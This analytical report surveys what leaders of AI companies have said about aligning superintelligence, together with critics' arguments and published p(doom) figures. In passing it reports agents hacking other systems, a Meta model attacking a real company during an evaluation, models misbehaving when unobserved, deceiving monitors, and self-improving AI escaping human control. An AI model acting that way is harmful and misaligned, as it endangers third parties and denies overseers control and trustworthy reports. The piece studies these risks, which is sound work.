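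His policy proposal is slightly more informative. On 14 July he called for an American standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become binding. He presumably thinks that some frontier models can pass, since there would otherwise be little point in such a body. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the first models to face the tests would be much less capable.

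Late in 2026 Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that AI systems "are not healthy yet", according to Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*. He was referring to recent cases in which autonomous agents had hacked into other systems, though he considered none of them major. He wanted secure environments for testing agents, and early access to new models for defenders before the public gets them. "Yet" may mean that he expects the systems to improve, but one word is weak evidence. Overall, he aims for safe AGI and seems to think it is possible.

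In January 2026, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can do, at 50% by 2028, but he gave no odds for alignment in that statement. In an October 2023 podcast interview, he said that containing or limiting a really capable system was probably not a winning strategy, and that developers should instead make it highly ethical from the start. He argued that a system that understood the world and human ethics well could reason carefully about whether an action was right before taking it.

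Legg's approach leaves less room for error than one that relies on containment. If he is right that containment would fail, people would have no good fallback for a system whose ethics turned out to be worse than they looked. Someone could think his approach is the best available and still doubt that it will work.

In a Financial Times interview published on 30 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu said that building AGI is still Google DeepMind's guiding ambition, although nobody agrees on how to define it, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He credited the recent sharp improvement in the company's models partly to AI systems helping to develop their successors. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reports that Google will keep people overseeing that process because of concerns about losing control.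 An Arabic version of the interview in Al Bayan specifies that the fear is of losing control of a superintelligence, and reports that he wants Google to reach AGI first.

Superintelligence comes up only once in the accounts of that interview, as a danger, and the commitment to human oversight is a rule about conduct.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is named after its aim. In its 2024 founding statement, the company said it planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

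Sutskever gave the fullest account of his views in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He imagined a superintelligence like a very gifted 15-year-old. It would not know how to do every job when it left the laboratory, but it could learn any of them quickly. Many copies working across the economy could pool what they learned. According to Ojha in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, he thought such a learner was 5 to 20 years away.

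That forecast is about capability, not about whether SSI will build the system or whether the system will be aligned.

According to The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*, Sutskever regards alignment as largely a problem of generalisation, meaning how well a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. People generalise well. A teenager who has learned not to cheat a friend usually understands, without being told, that she shouldn't cheat a stranger. If a model learned human values that robustly, it would keep to them even in situations its developers hadn't foreseen. On this view, research into why people generalise better than models would help with both capability and safety, which may be why SSI pursues them together.

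He also suggested that a superintelligence could care about sentient life in general, including people, animals and any AI systems that can feel. Patel objected that most sentient beings might one day be digital, leaving humans in the minority. If there were 99 digital minds for every human and the system gave each mind equal weight, human interests would count for only 1% of the total. The system could then do exactly what SSI designed it to do and still act against what most people want. Sutskever accepted the difficulty and treated the idea as one option among several. Ojha likewise describes it as a candidate direction, not a finished solution.

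Two other things he told Patel suggest some caution. He said he now thought it more important to release AI gradually, so that people can see what it is like, whereas SSI's original plan was to go straight to superintelligence. He also thought it would help a great deal if someone could cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, but he wasn't sure how. Someone certain that the system would be benevolent would have less reason to want a cap.

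His public comments since then have been brief. When Nvidia announced an investment in SSI on 27 July 2026, Sutskever said the company had research that deserved to be scaled up and would now have a large computer for it. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) adds that Nvidia agreed to invest only after getting rare access to SSI's secret research, and that SSI had shown no product or public demonstration in two years. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) speculated that a product might be close.

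Sutskever evidently thinks some of SSI's research works. He didn't say whether he meant research on capability, alignment or both, and outsiders can't check. His statements are consistent with aiming for aligned superintelligence, believing it is possible and having a rough idea of how to build it, but he doesn't say in them that SSI will probably succeed.

### Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence"

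In a letter of 30 July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence became a tool for individuals or a force that replaced large parts of society. He returned to the subject in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). According to Axios's summary, he was by then presenting widely available superintelligence as a protection against control by a few companies and governments.

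He gave the full argument two weeks later in a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). It begins by forecasting that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". It then discusses alignment more directly than most executives do.

Zuckerberg says the usual view of alignment is that researchers with enough time could perfect a single benevolent superintelligence, and he calls this view "fundamentally flawed". He objects that people want incompatible things, so a single system would have to favour some people's values over others'. He would rather have billions of agents, each aligned with its user, which would keep one another in check much as competing people and institutions do now.

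He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer, which would let someone win cases they deserved to lose if only they had one, but would make the courts fairer than they are today if everyone did. He also says that one person with a superintelligence for cyberattacks could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair the weaknesses first.

The objection about incompatible values is a good one against a system meant to please everybody. It is weaker against the more modest aim of a system that doesn't kill people or take control from them, because people who disagree about taxes and religion mostly share that aim.

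He then argues that alignment will come with success in the market. People won't give an agent their private details and important tasks unless they trust it, and they won't trust it if it works against them. So, he says, if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He thinks this should be enough for a safe future.

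Zuckerberg's argument is weakest where it moves from trust to alignment. Billions of people will adopt an agent only if they believe it serves them, but they could be wrong. With billions of users, someone would notice many everyday faults that a small team of testers would miss, such as an agent booking the wrong flight or favouring an advertiser. But an agent that behaved well until it had the opportunity to do something much worse would look trustworthy to its users. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that one of Meta's models, Muse Spark 1.1, attacked a real company during an evaluation in early August, so Meta has some direct experience of agents doing what nobody wanted.

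Zuckerberg's argument is weaker on recursive self-improvement, which could produce the single dominant superintelligence he most wants to avoid. He says that once AI can improve itself, any company that doesn't give it substantial computing power for that purpose will fall behind. He supposes that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. With 1% of the world's computing power, it would then have the equivalent of 100%, against 99% for everybody else combined.

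He proposes that companies devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals and only a minority to self-improvement. By his own figures, this might not preserve the balance. If self-improving AI got 10% of the computing power and was 100 times as efficient, it would have about 92% of the effective computing power (10 units, against 0.9 for people's agents). The balance would be preserved if the AI shared its discoveries and made people's agents equally efficient. But then everyone would be relying on the self-improving system to share its discoveries honestly, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

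Zuckerberg doesn't claim to have solved that problem. He writes that any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is by definition advancing its own goals, and that it is "not clear that there is any way to expect benevolence" from a superintelligence that people don't direct. He says companies should watch such systems closely and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour.

In a post on X on 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg (2026) put more emphasis on incentives. He wrote that people won't want misaligned agents and that companies face liability for harm, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking anyone else to do the same. He thought alignment was quickly becoming one of the most important capabilities, so he saw little sense in slowing capabilities until alignment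 caught up.

He therefore seems to expect alignment in his own sense, meaning agents that serve their users. He makes this conditional on mass adoption, but in the essay he treats mass adoption as something Meta will bring about. He is also "optimistic" about the coming decades if Meta's values lead the way. He expresses doubt about alignment for a superintelligence that acts on its own, which is the kind most researchers worry about. Quoting him as confident about aligned superintelligence could therefore mislead readers unless the quotation specifies which kind he means.

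Zuckerberg also says in the essay that he doesn't understand why people who believe AI will eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. If he means this, he probably doesn't expect superintelligence to go badly, since he is building it himself. But he has a product to sell, and pessimism about AI would not help him sell it.

### Suleyman and Musk

Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder of DeepMind, is chief executive of Microsoft AI. According to Observer, his work there focuses on the goal of "humanist superintelligence", and he recently wrote Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct, which is meant to keep frontier models under human control.

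In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman asked how people were going to contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. He prefers systems with limited freedom to act, built for particular purposes such as medicine. If Microsoft built only those, it might avoid the hardest form of the problem, so Suleyman could be confident about its AI while doubting that anybody can align an unrestricted superintelligence. A superb medical system also might not count as superintelligence, since it might be no better than people at most other things.

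Elon Musk has argued that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. He made this argument in a television interview in April 2023 and again that July, when he launched xAI with the stated purpose of understanding the universe. For the same reason, he wants AI to be curious and to seek the truth, and he thinks it is dangerous to train a model to say things that are false but polite.

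Musk's theory is open to two serious doubts. First, a curious superintelligence might preserve people without letting them live as they wish, just as a biologist may find mice fascinating and still keep them in cages. It might also decide that a few thousand people were enough to study. Second, developers would have to give the system a lasting curiosity about the right things, and Musk assumes they have already done so.

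He is therefore conditionally confident of survival, which is less than alignment. He has also occasionally put numbers on the risk of catastrophe, but they don't come from the theory.

In September 2026 Musk responded to Amodei's essay on pacing by posting "Dario is right" on X. Punto Informatico therefore lists him, along with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who suggest slowing AI until developers have solved its safety problems. The list is a journalist's summary and probably makes the two men's positions sound more alike than they are. Musk's support for a slowdown suggests that he thinks the present pace is too dangerous, but it doesn't show what he expects at a slower one.

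### DeepSeek and Alibaba

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that the company's goal was AGI and that he thought people would achieve it within his lifetime, perhaps in two, five or ten years.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was among the most explicit of these leaders in naming superintelligence as a goal. He said at the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was now certain but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. His roadmap had three stages: AI that learns from people, AI that acts in the world to assist them, and AI that improves itself.

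Neither man has made a well-known forecast about whether such a system would be aligned, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey. Both men's expectations about alignment should therefore be recorded as unknown. They may be confident or worried, or they may never have thought much about the question. A Chinese executive may also have political or commercial reasons to avoid the subject, and a company may have left the survey unanswered only because nobody had time for it.

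### Leaders who reject the question

Some leaders don't say whether they expect aligned superintelligence because they doubt that it makes sense to plan for superintelligence, or that it would be hard to control. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, told the New York Times in April 2024 that talk of AGI was really about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. Someone who thinks AGI is a quasi-religious idea has no reason to estimate the chance of aligning something even more capable.

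Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start AMI Labs, argued in a September 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because evolution favoured it in a social species, and an AI would not acquire it merely by being clever. Critics usually reply that a system could seek power without any such instinct, because power is useful for almost any goal. Someone persuaded by LeCun might expect alignment to be fairly easy and see little reason to ask about it.

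Nvidia is included here because it sells chips to most of the companies in this section, though it is not itself an AGI project in the sense used here. On 15 September 2026, at the same conference where Altman said he was very confident, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is an engineering problem" and that new laws were unnecessary. He said a company that finds its product won't be safe should "take a pause and make sure you get it right" (The Irish Times). ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he also argued that people can control AI systems because people build them. Zuckerberg said he agreed with Huang about safety.

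The fact that people build AI doesn't by itself show that they can control it. People also build financial markets and computer viruses, and they have lost control of both. Huang's advice to pause works well for a product whose faults appear before release, as a chip's usually do. It would help much less with a system that hid its faults or did its damage during training. Huang is plainly confident that companies can keep AI safe, but he was talking about products released into a market, and he didn't say whether he would be equally confident about a superintelligence.

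### The statements compared

| Company | Leader | Statement | Date | Attitude expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | AI systems "are not healthy yet" and need secure testing. | Late 2026 | Aims at safe AGI and seems to think it possible |
| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg | Minimal AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. | January 2026 | Gives odds for AGI, none there for alignment |
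| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | AGI is the guiding ambition, and people will keep overseeing AI that improves AI. | 30 November 2026 | Aims at AGI and states a rule about oversight |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | The company has research that deserves to be scaled up. | 27 July 2026 | Aims at safe superintelligence and thinks it possible |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Any company that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind. | 15 September 2026 | Expects agents aligned with their users, but doubts that a superintelligence acting on its own would be benevolent |
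| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman | Frontier models should remain subordinate to human control. | By September 2026 | Aims at "humanist superintelligence" and states a rule |
| xAI | Elon Musk | "Dario is right" about pacing. | September 2026 | Wants a slower pace; in 2023, expected survival on the condition that AI is curious |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | The company's destination is AGI. | July 2024 | Aims at AGI; silent on alignment |
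| Alibaba | Eddie Wu | AGI is certain, and superintelligence is the ultimate goal. | September 2025 | Aims at superintelligence; silent on alignment |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch | He does not believe in AGI. | April 2024 | Rejects the question |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | AI need not have a drive to dominate. | September 2019 | Doubts that control would be hard |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Safety is an engineering problem. | 15 September 2026 | Expects companies to keep AI safe, without mentioning superintelligence |

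## The criticism that the belief is seldom stated

Few of the leaders discussed so far have said outright that they expect to align a superintelligence, and fewer have explained why. Several critics, many of them writers on LessWrong, consider this silence a serious failing in people who are trying to build one.

### The argument

Different critics emphasise different points, but most of their complaint fits into one argument.

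1. Building superintelligence is defensible only if the builders have good grounds to expect a good result, or to expect a worse one if they abstain.
2. Everyone would bear the risk, so the builders should make those grounds public.
3. The public can judge the grounds only if the builders state them in a form that evidence could show to be wrong.
4. Leaders rarely do this.
5. Therefore the public can't tell whether the leaders' work is defensible.

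A claim such as "AI will go well if we are careful" is almost impossible to disprove, because after any disaster the speaker could say that somebody had not been careful. Anyone with access to the test results could check a claim like this invented one: "By the end of 2028, our monitoring will catch nine out of ten deceptive models that outside testers plant among honest ones."

The argument is about disclosure, so it could be sound even if every leader were privately confident of success. It also allows for a leader who thinks success is unlikely but believes a rival would do worse. That leader would owe the public the reasons for thinking the rival would do worse.

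Some people go further and infer that leaders don't claim to expect success because they don't expect it. The strength of this inference depends on how often a confident leader would say nothing. Suppose an observer initially thinks a particular leader is equally likely to expect aligned superintelligence or not. If 70% of confident leaders and 90% of doubtful ones would say nothing, the leader's silence should raise the observer's probability that the leader is doubtful from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. If only 20% of confident leaders would say nothing instead, it should rise to about 82%.

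These figures are invented, but 70% seems closer to the truth than 20%. Lawyers may dislike anything resembling a guarantee, and an executive who promises a safe superintelligence can easily sound reckless. So a leader's silence is probably weak evidence of what they expect.

### The 2022 challenge

The best-known early version of the criticism, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022), called for plans rather than forecasts. Rob Bensinger wrote it on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, and another colleague, Nate Soares, endorsed the point. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's alignment plan but strongly praised the company for publishing one, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had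 a plan, even a secret one.

Bensinger argued that a project that writes down its plan has to state its crucial assumptions in one place. Other people can then spot inconsistencies, and the project can notice when new information undermines an assumption. He accepted that a company might blur some details, for example to avoid giving away insights about how to build AGI. But he wanted something much more concrete than "expect this to go well because we'll be particularly conscientious about safety".

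This demand was fairly modest. A company could meet it with a plan that its own leaders gave a one in ten chance of working, so even a perfect response wouldn't have shown that anyone expected success. When a reader asked about MIRI's own plan for solving alignment, Bensinger said it didn't have one, because none of the research directions it knew of offered significant hope. He thought a plan was more necessary for organisations trying to build AGI, which MIRI was not, and that seems fair.

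MIRI had weaker support for its claim that the companies had no plan, since it hadn't asked them. Some readers objected to this when Bensinger posted the challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum. One said they would be very surprised if the companies had done very little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they hadn't reached a consensus or clearly written down their thinking. Soares had similarly guessed that individuals had pieces of plans that their organisations hadn't agreed on. Bensinger said he hoped MIRI was wrong, and that readers should trust it less if it was.

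The complaint that DeepMind and Anthropic had published nothing was out of date within a few months. A commenter's list of official statements includes one from DeepMind on 7 March 2023 and one from Anthropic dated 8 March, apparently of the same year.

A reader who spent about two hours responding to the challenge raised a more durable problem. He asked who at OpenAI endorsed its plan, and guessed that the alignment team did but the leadership didn't. He also wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could turn out false, and have a system for changing course if they did. He compared the plan to a mathematical proof where the reader can't tell which step would fail if one of the theorem's assumptions were false.

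*OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* (2023) partly fills the gap by listing possible discoveries that should lead OpenAI to abandon the plan. One would be that the alignment team can't build an AI that does useful alignment research without being potentially dangerous. Another would be that building AI assistants teaches researchers nothing about how to recognise deceptive plans. The post expresses doubt that OpenAI's chief executive would stop work on capabilities after such a discovery, even if the alignment team asked.

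OpenAI did set itself one goal that outsiders can check. In July 2023 it announced a team to solve the technical problem of aligning a superintelligence within four years, as *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) recounts. If the problem is still unsolved in July 2027, OpenAI will have missed its goal, but that wouldn't show that its leaders were wrong about the odds, because people often set deadlines they doubt they can meet.

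### Whether leaders should answer in person

Some critics say that a chief executive who is getting extremely rich by building a machine that might kill everybody should publicly debate a serious critic at least once. The opponent could be a Nobel Prize winner in the executive's field who thinks the work should stop.

A common reply is that if a company's researchers have a sound answer to a technical objection, the answer is no better when the chief executive repeats it. That is true when the question is whether the belief in success is justified. But a researcher's argument, however good, doesn't show much about whether the chief executive holds that belief. A debate with the chief executive would help, although a skilled speaker could probably get through one without saying anything definite.

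Defenders also point out that the leaders and their families would die in a catastrophe too, so they would be unlikely to continue if they expected one. Critics answer that people are good at rationalising. An executive can avoid the best-informed pessimists, think of the danger as science fiction, and focus on how much worse a rival would be.

The leaders' personal stake is decent evidence that they don't think disaster is nearly certain. It doesn't show that they expect aligned superintelligence, since an ambitious person might accept a 20% risk of death or doubt that anyone will build superintelligence at all. If the critics are right that leaders have rationalised their way into optimism, that optimism is sincere, and they may well hold the belief without good reasons for it.

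By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had largely given up on learning what leaders think from what they publish. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises governments not to give the heads of AI companies any sway over plans to stop the race to superintelligence. In a footnote, they call the companies' public writings "heavy on spin and short on substance". They add that these writings often switch between contradictory claims as convenient, and don't seem to be honest accounts even of the leaders' own views.

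The supplement makes a partial exception for Hassabis. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he is the only head of a leading laboratory its authors had seen consistently keep his word, though they say they have low confidence in this judgement and mean it only relative to the other heads. If they are right, his statements deserve a little more weight than his rivals', but he has said very little about the odds of alignment.

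This distrust is hard to reconcile with the 2022 challenge, because if nothing leaders write is a reliable guide to their views, publishing more won't reassure anybody. The two positions are most consistent if the critics want claims that outsiders can check without trusting the speaker, such as specific public predictions. A leader might lie about feeling confident, but they couldn't easily hide a failed prediction.

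### Does Amodei believe in superintelligence?

The criticism usually assumes that a leader has a belief about superintelligence and doesn't state it. RobertM, a developer and administrator of LessWrong, questioned this assumption about Amodei in *dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. He wrote that many people's relationship with Anthropic is based on a false idea of what its chief executive thinks. He uses "believe in superintelligence" to mean thinking that intelligence beyond the human level would bring much more power to steer the world, and that building it is practical.

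Much of RobertM's evidence is old, including a 2013 discussion of strategy with Yudkowsky, in which Amodei took part as a science adviser, and a panel from 2017. On the panel, Amodei suggested that people might not need to teach an AI all of human morality, and might only need systems that put the world in a better place by doing "particular engineering tasks". RobertM also says that several Anthropic employees confirmed to him that Amodei took superintelligence less seriously than they did.

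A commenter also cited an interview by the columnist Ross Douthat in which Amodei spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence". Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much better than 100 million geniuses at some problems, because in fields such as biology somebody still has to run experiments and get medicines through regulators. If a drug trial must follow patients for five years, for example, a smarter AI can't finish it in one. Critics replied that a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than people, and that nobody knows how much it could learn from existing data.

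Later in the same interview, Amodei said that an AI that didn't have to care about people could perhaps go to Mars and build its own automated factories and society. He called this a different problem from his own, which was to build systems that improve human society at a humane speed. So he may think the main limit on change is the need to bring people along. If so, he could accept that a far more powerful system is possible.

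Other commenters thought Amodei might believe in superintelligence and avoid the word because using it would lose him political support. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay on the benefits of AI, he complained that science-fiction talk reads like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture" and puts most people off. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticised AI pessimists for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". These passages show that he chooses his words with an audience in mind, but they don't show what he believes. RobertM considered this explanation and still thought Amodei was mostly sincere, because Amodei's recent views follow fairly naturally from what he said in 2017, years after the Yudkowsky discussion but before he founded a company.

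One commenter explained "superintelligence" by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster, a collective one combines many smaller minds into a far more capable whole, and a quality one is vastly smarter than a human mind in how well it thinks. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would probably count as both a speed and a collective superintelligence. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* (2026) reports that he expects AI to be "better than humans at essentially everything" soon.

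Some of Amodei's critics therefore assume that he expects superintelligence. Liron Shapira, in *What Dario Amodei Misses in The Adolescence* (2026), says Amodei thinks it is a couple of years away. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), treats "powerful AI" as Amodei's name for superintelligence. RobertM's claim is about how much something like Bostrom's quality superintelligence could do, and how quickly.

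One commenter offered a third explanation, that Amodei regards anything far beyond powerful AI as outside his responsibility. On this view, he thinks the people and AI systems of the near future should deal with superintelligence, and that planning for it now would distract him from the systems he is building. He would be neither denying that superintelligence is possible nor hiding a belief in it.

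Each explanation predicts something different that an outsider might one day observe.

| Explanation | What Amodei would say in private | What Anthropic's long-range plans would cover | How he would answer if asked what AI could do after ten years of improving itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lacks the critics' concept | The same doubts he expresses in public | Systems up to roughly the level of powerful AI | Physical and social limits would still hold it to about the pace of many geniuses |
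| He avoids the word | He expects systems far beyond powerful AI | Those systems in some detail | Vaguely in public and specifically in private |
| He leaves it to others | It is possible, but not his job | A handover of the problem to later people and AI systems | It might do vastly more, but he can't usefully plan for that |

The employees' reports count against the idea that Amodei avoids the word, because staff would presumably hear his private views. But RobertM paraphrases the reports and doesn't name the employees. Amodei's warning in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement could outrun human control is weak evidence for the idea. Someone who saw few gains from extra intelligence would have less to fear from recursive self-improvement, but AI could escape control well before it became a "Machine God".

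The explanation is probably a mixture. Amodei seems to think superintelligence is possible, to expect it to change the world more slowly than his critics expect, and to dislike the word. If so, his belief that people can build AI safely was never a forecast about superintelligence in RobertM's sense, and critics can't fairly accuse him of hiding one. But they can reasonably ask who should make that forecast if the head of a company whose AI may help build such a system doesn't.

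### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz raised a different complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2 December 2026), which applies even if Amodei is talking only about powerful AI. He wrote that Amodei doesn't argue "so much as assert" that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. He calls Amodei's position the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", meaning the view that competent, moderately cautious work can bring the risks down to an acceptable level. This view resembles the reliance on conscientiousness that Bensinger had found inadequate four years earlier.

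He objects to Amodei's claim that the right choices could make the risks very small. The factors Amodei lists in support, such as careful training, are a good reason to think that the risk depends on people's choices, but not that the best choices would make it very small. Similarly, good equipment and patience might cut a climber's chance of dying on a dangerous mountain from one in five to one in twenty. Those choices would matter a lot, but the mountain would still be very dangerous.

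Mowshowitz agrees with part of the theory. He accepts that careless developers could make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he doubts whether the same approach will work for superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

He also says that Amodei "has to take this position", because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front in order to pull other companies towards better practices. This is a reason to examine Amodei's claim closely, but it could still be true. Many people's work makes sense only if their beliefs are true, including the work of people who have spent their careers warning about AI.

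The name Mowshowitz chose makes Amodei's view sound less developed than it is. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* (2026), Amodei said in September that a slower pace would let companies put more resources into operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and testing. He had also explained why he thinks current models are useful to study. So he has said where he expects safety to come from, but to answer Mowshowitz he would also need to explain why success with today's models should carry over to much more capable ones, and roughly how much risk would remain.

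### Replies to the criticism

Company researchers engage with critics, and some have defended their work. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) gives the views of eight members of the team on Yudkowsky's arguments for expecting disaster, with tables of who agreed and disagreed with each. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, thanked the people who answered the 2022 challenge and directed them to a longer post on why he was optimistic about OpenAI's approach.

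But the DeepMind post has a disclaimer that its contributors speak only for themselves. Leike led OpenAI's alignment work but didn't run the company, and the reader who doubted that its leadership endorsed the plan could also have doubted that they shared his optimism. These exchanges are good evidence of what alignment researchers think, but only indirect evidence of what the people they work for think.

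Leaders have also been fairly open about the dangers. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, praised Google DeepMind in *Import AI 407* for its honesty about misalignment. He imagined a carmaker announcing that some of its trucks break the speed limit when they think nobody is watching, and that no one is sure why. He was perplexed that people paid so little attention when AI companies said comparable things, and noted that some took it for marketing. This openness is a good reply to the charge that the industry hides the problem, but it doesn't explain why the industry expects to solve it, and arguably makes that question more pressing.

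Another defence is that leaders who don't know whether alignment will succeed shouldn't pretend to. But uncertainty alone can't explain why they make concrete guesses about what AI will do and so few about whether it will be aligned. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that nobody can know the future "with any certainty or precision", but he still made detailed guesses about AI's benefits because he thought a concrete vision would advance discussion more than a hedged one. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Legg and Altman have also given dates for AI capabilities.

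There are better reasons to avoid a precise forecast. Alignment has no long record of past attempts to base a success rate on, and a figure such as 83% would suggest knowledge that nobody has. The outcome also depends on the leader's own decisions, so a forecast would partly be a prediction of their own behaviour. A participant in the LessWrong dispute suggested that Anthropic's culture discourages confident claims about speculative matters, and that people there are expected to be able to back up their public statements. If that is right, one would expect even a confident Anthropic executive to stay silent about superintelligence. By the same standard, though, Amodei should be able to back up his claim that the right choices would make the risks very small.

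These points are reasons not to demand an exact probability, but leaders could still be specific by giving a wide range, saying whether they think success is more likely than not, or predicting the result of a particular experiment.

### How far the autumn of 2026 answered it

The statements of autumn 2026 answered much of the criticism. Altman said plainly that no laboratory had solved alignment, and Amodei gave his reasons for slowing down and for not stopping. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), a post on The Algorithmic Bridge, notes that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's proposal soon after he published it. It is no longer accurate to say that the leaders of the main companies avoid the subject.

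Embedded evaluators, with employee-like access, could also help check some of the leaders' claims. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them, and Altman had promised to allow them at OpenAI. They verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment, so they may well learn whether a company's own results support its chief executive's confidence, though not necessarily what he expects.

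Zuckerberg wrote that any laboratory that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind. This is one of the more testable recent claims, since it would be false if a company that neglected alignment led the market for several years. His August essay also gave an explicit argument for expecting aligned agents, so the criticism that leaders don't give their reasons hardly applies to him, though his reasons are weak.

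A narrower but still important version of the criticism applies to Altman and Amodei. Altman said on stage that he was "very confident" without explaining why, and Amodei hasn't closed the gap that Mowshowitz pointed out. They could answer the criticism without publishing a probability. They could name a result that would make them think alignment was failing, such as a new model deceiving its monitors in more than a certain share of tests, and say what they would do if they saw it. Amodei named no such result when he promised to stop building AI, and the safeguards that Altman and Brockman want before each new threshold are still too loosely specified for an outsider to tell when a company has failed to provide them.

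## The odds given by leaders, employees and surveyed researchers

A few leaders, and many researchers inside and outside their companies, have estimated the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, often called p(doom). Each estimate covers a particular event over a particular period, but people who repeat it often leave out one or both. Even when both are stated, a person's p(doom) sets only a loose upper limit on how likely they think aligned superintelligence is.

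### The leaders' figures

In February 2025 Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%, according to Pillay, who mentions no time span. Musk may have said this on Joe Rogan's podcast, where he predicted that month that AI would be smarter than all humans combined by around 2029 or 2030. Shontell gives Musk's usual estimate as 10% to 20%.

That July, after releasing the model Grok 4, Musk said of AI, "Most likely it'll be good", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Judging by his figures and his words, Musk expects things to go well. But he was talking about AI in general, and a good outcome need not involve xAI building an aligned superintelligence.

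Amodei gave his clearest figures at an Axios conference in Washington on 17 September 2025. Asked for his p(doom), he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%. Journalists often quote an older range of 10% to 25%, from an October 2023 podcast interview with Logan Bartlett. He gave that range as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, whether through misuse, conflict or failures of the AI itself.

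Journalists tend to report these odds as if they were for a narrower event than the one the leader described. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defines p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, then gives Amodei's as 10% to 25%. His estimate was for things going really badly, which could also include a lasting dictatorship or an engineered pandemic, so his odds of disaster from misalignment alone might be well below 25%.

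The 75% is the closest Amodei has come to saying outright that he expects success, but it covers the whole future of AI, not just Anthropic's part in it. His two figures also leave out any middling outcome, which suggests that he was putting round numbers on a rough feeling while on stage. He gave them a year before he called for a slowdown, so his estimate may have changed.

Google's Sundar Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic, but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely people are to rally and prevent a catastrophe. He was describing the danger before anyone responds to it. A p(doom) normally takes the response into account, so his could be quite low.

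Altman told Fortune on 11 September 2026 that it was unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026). He did not give his own estimate. Shontell wrote in her feature that he insisted OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not.

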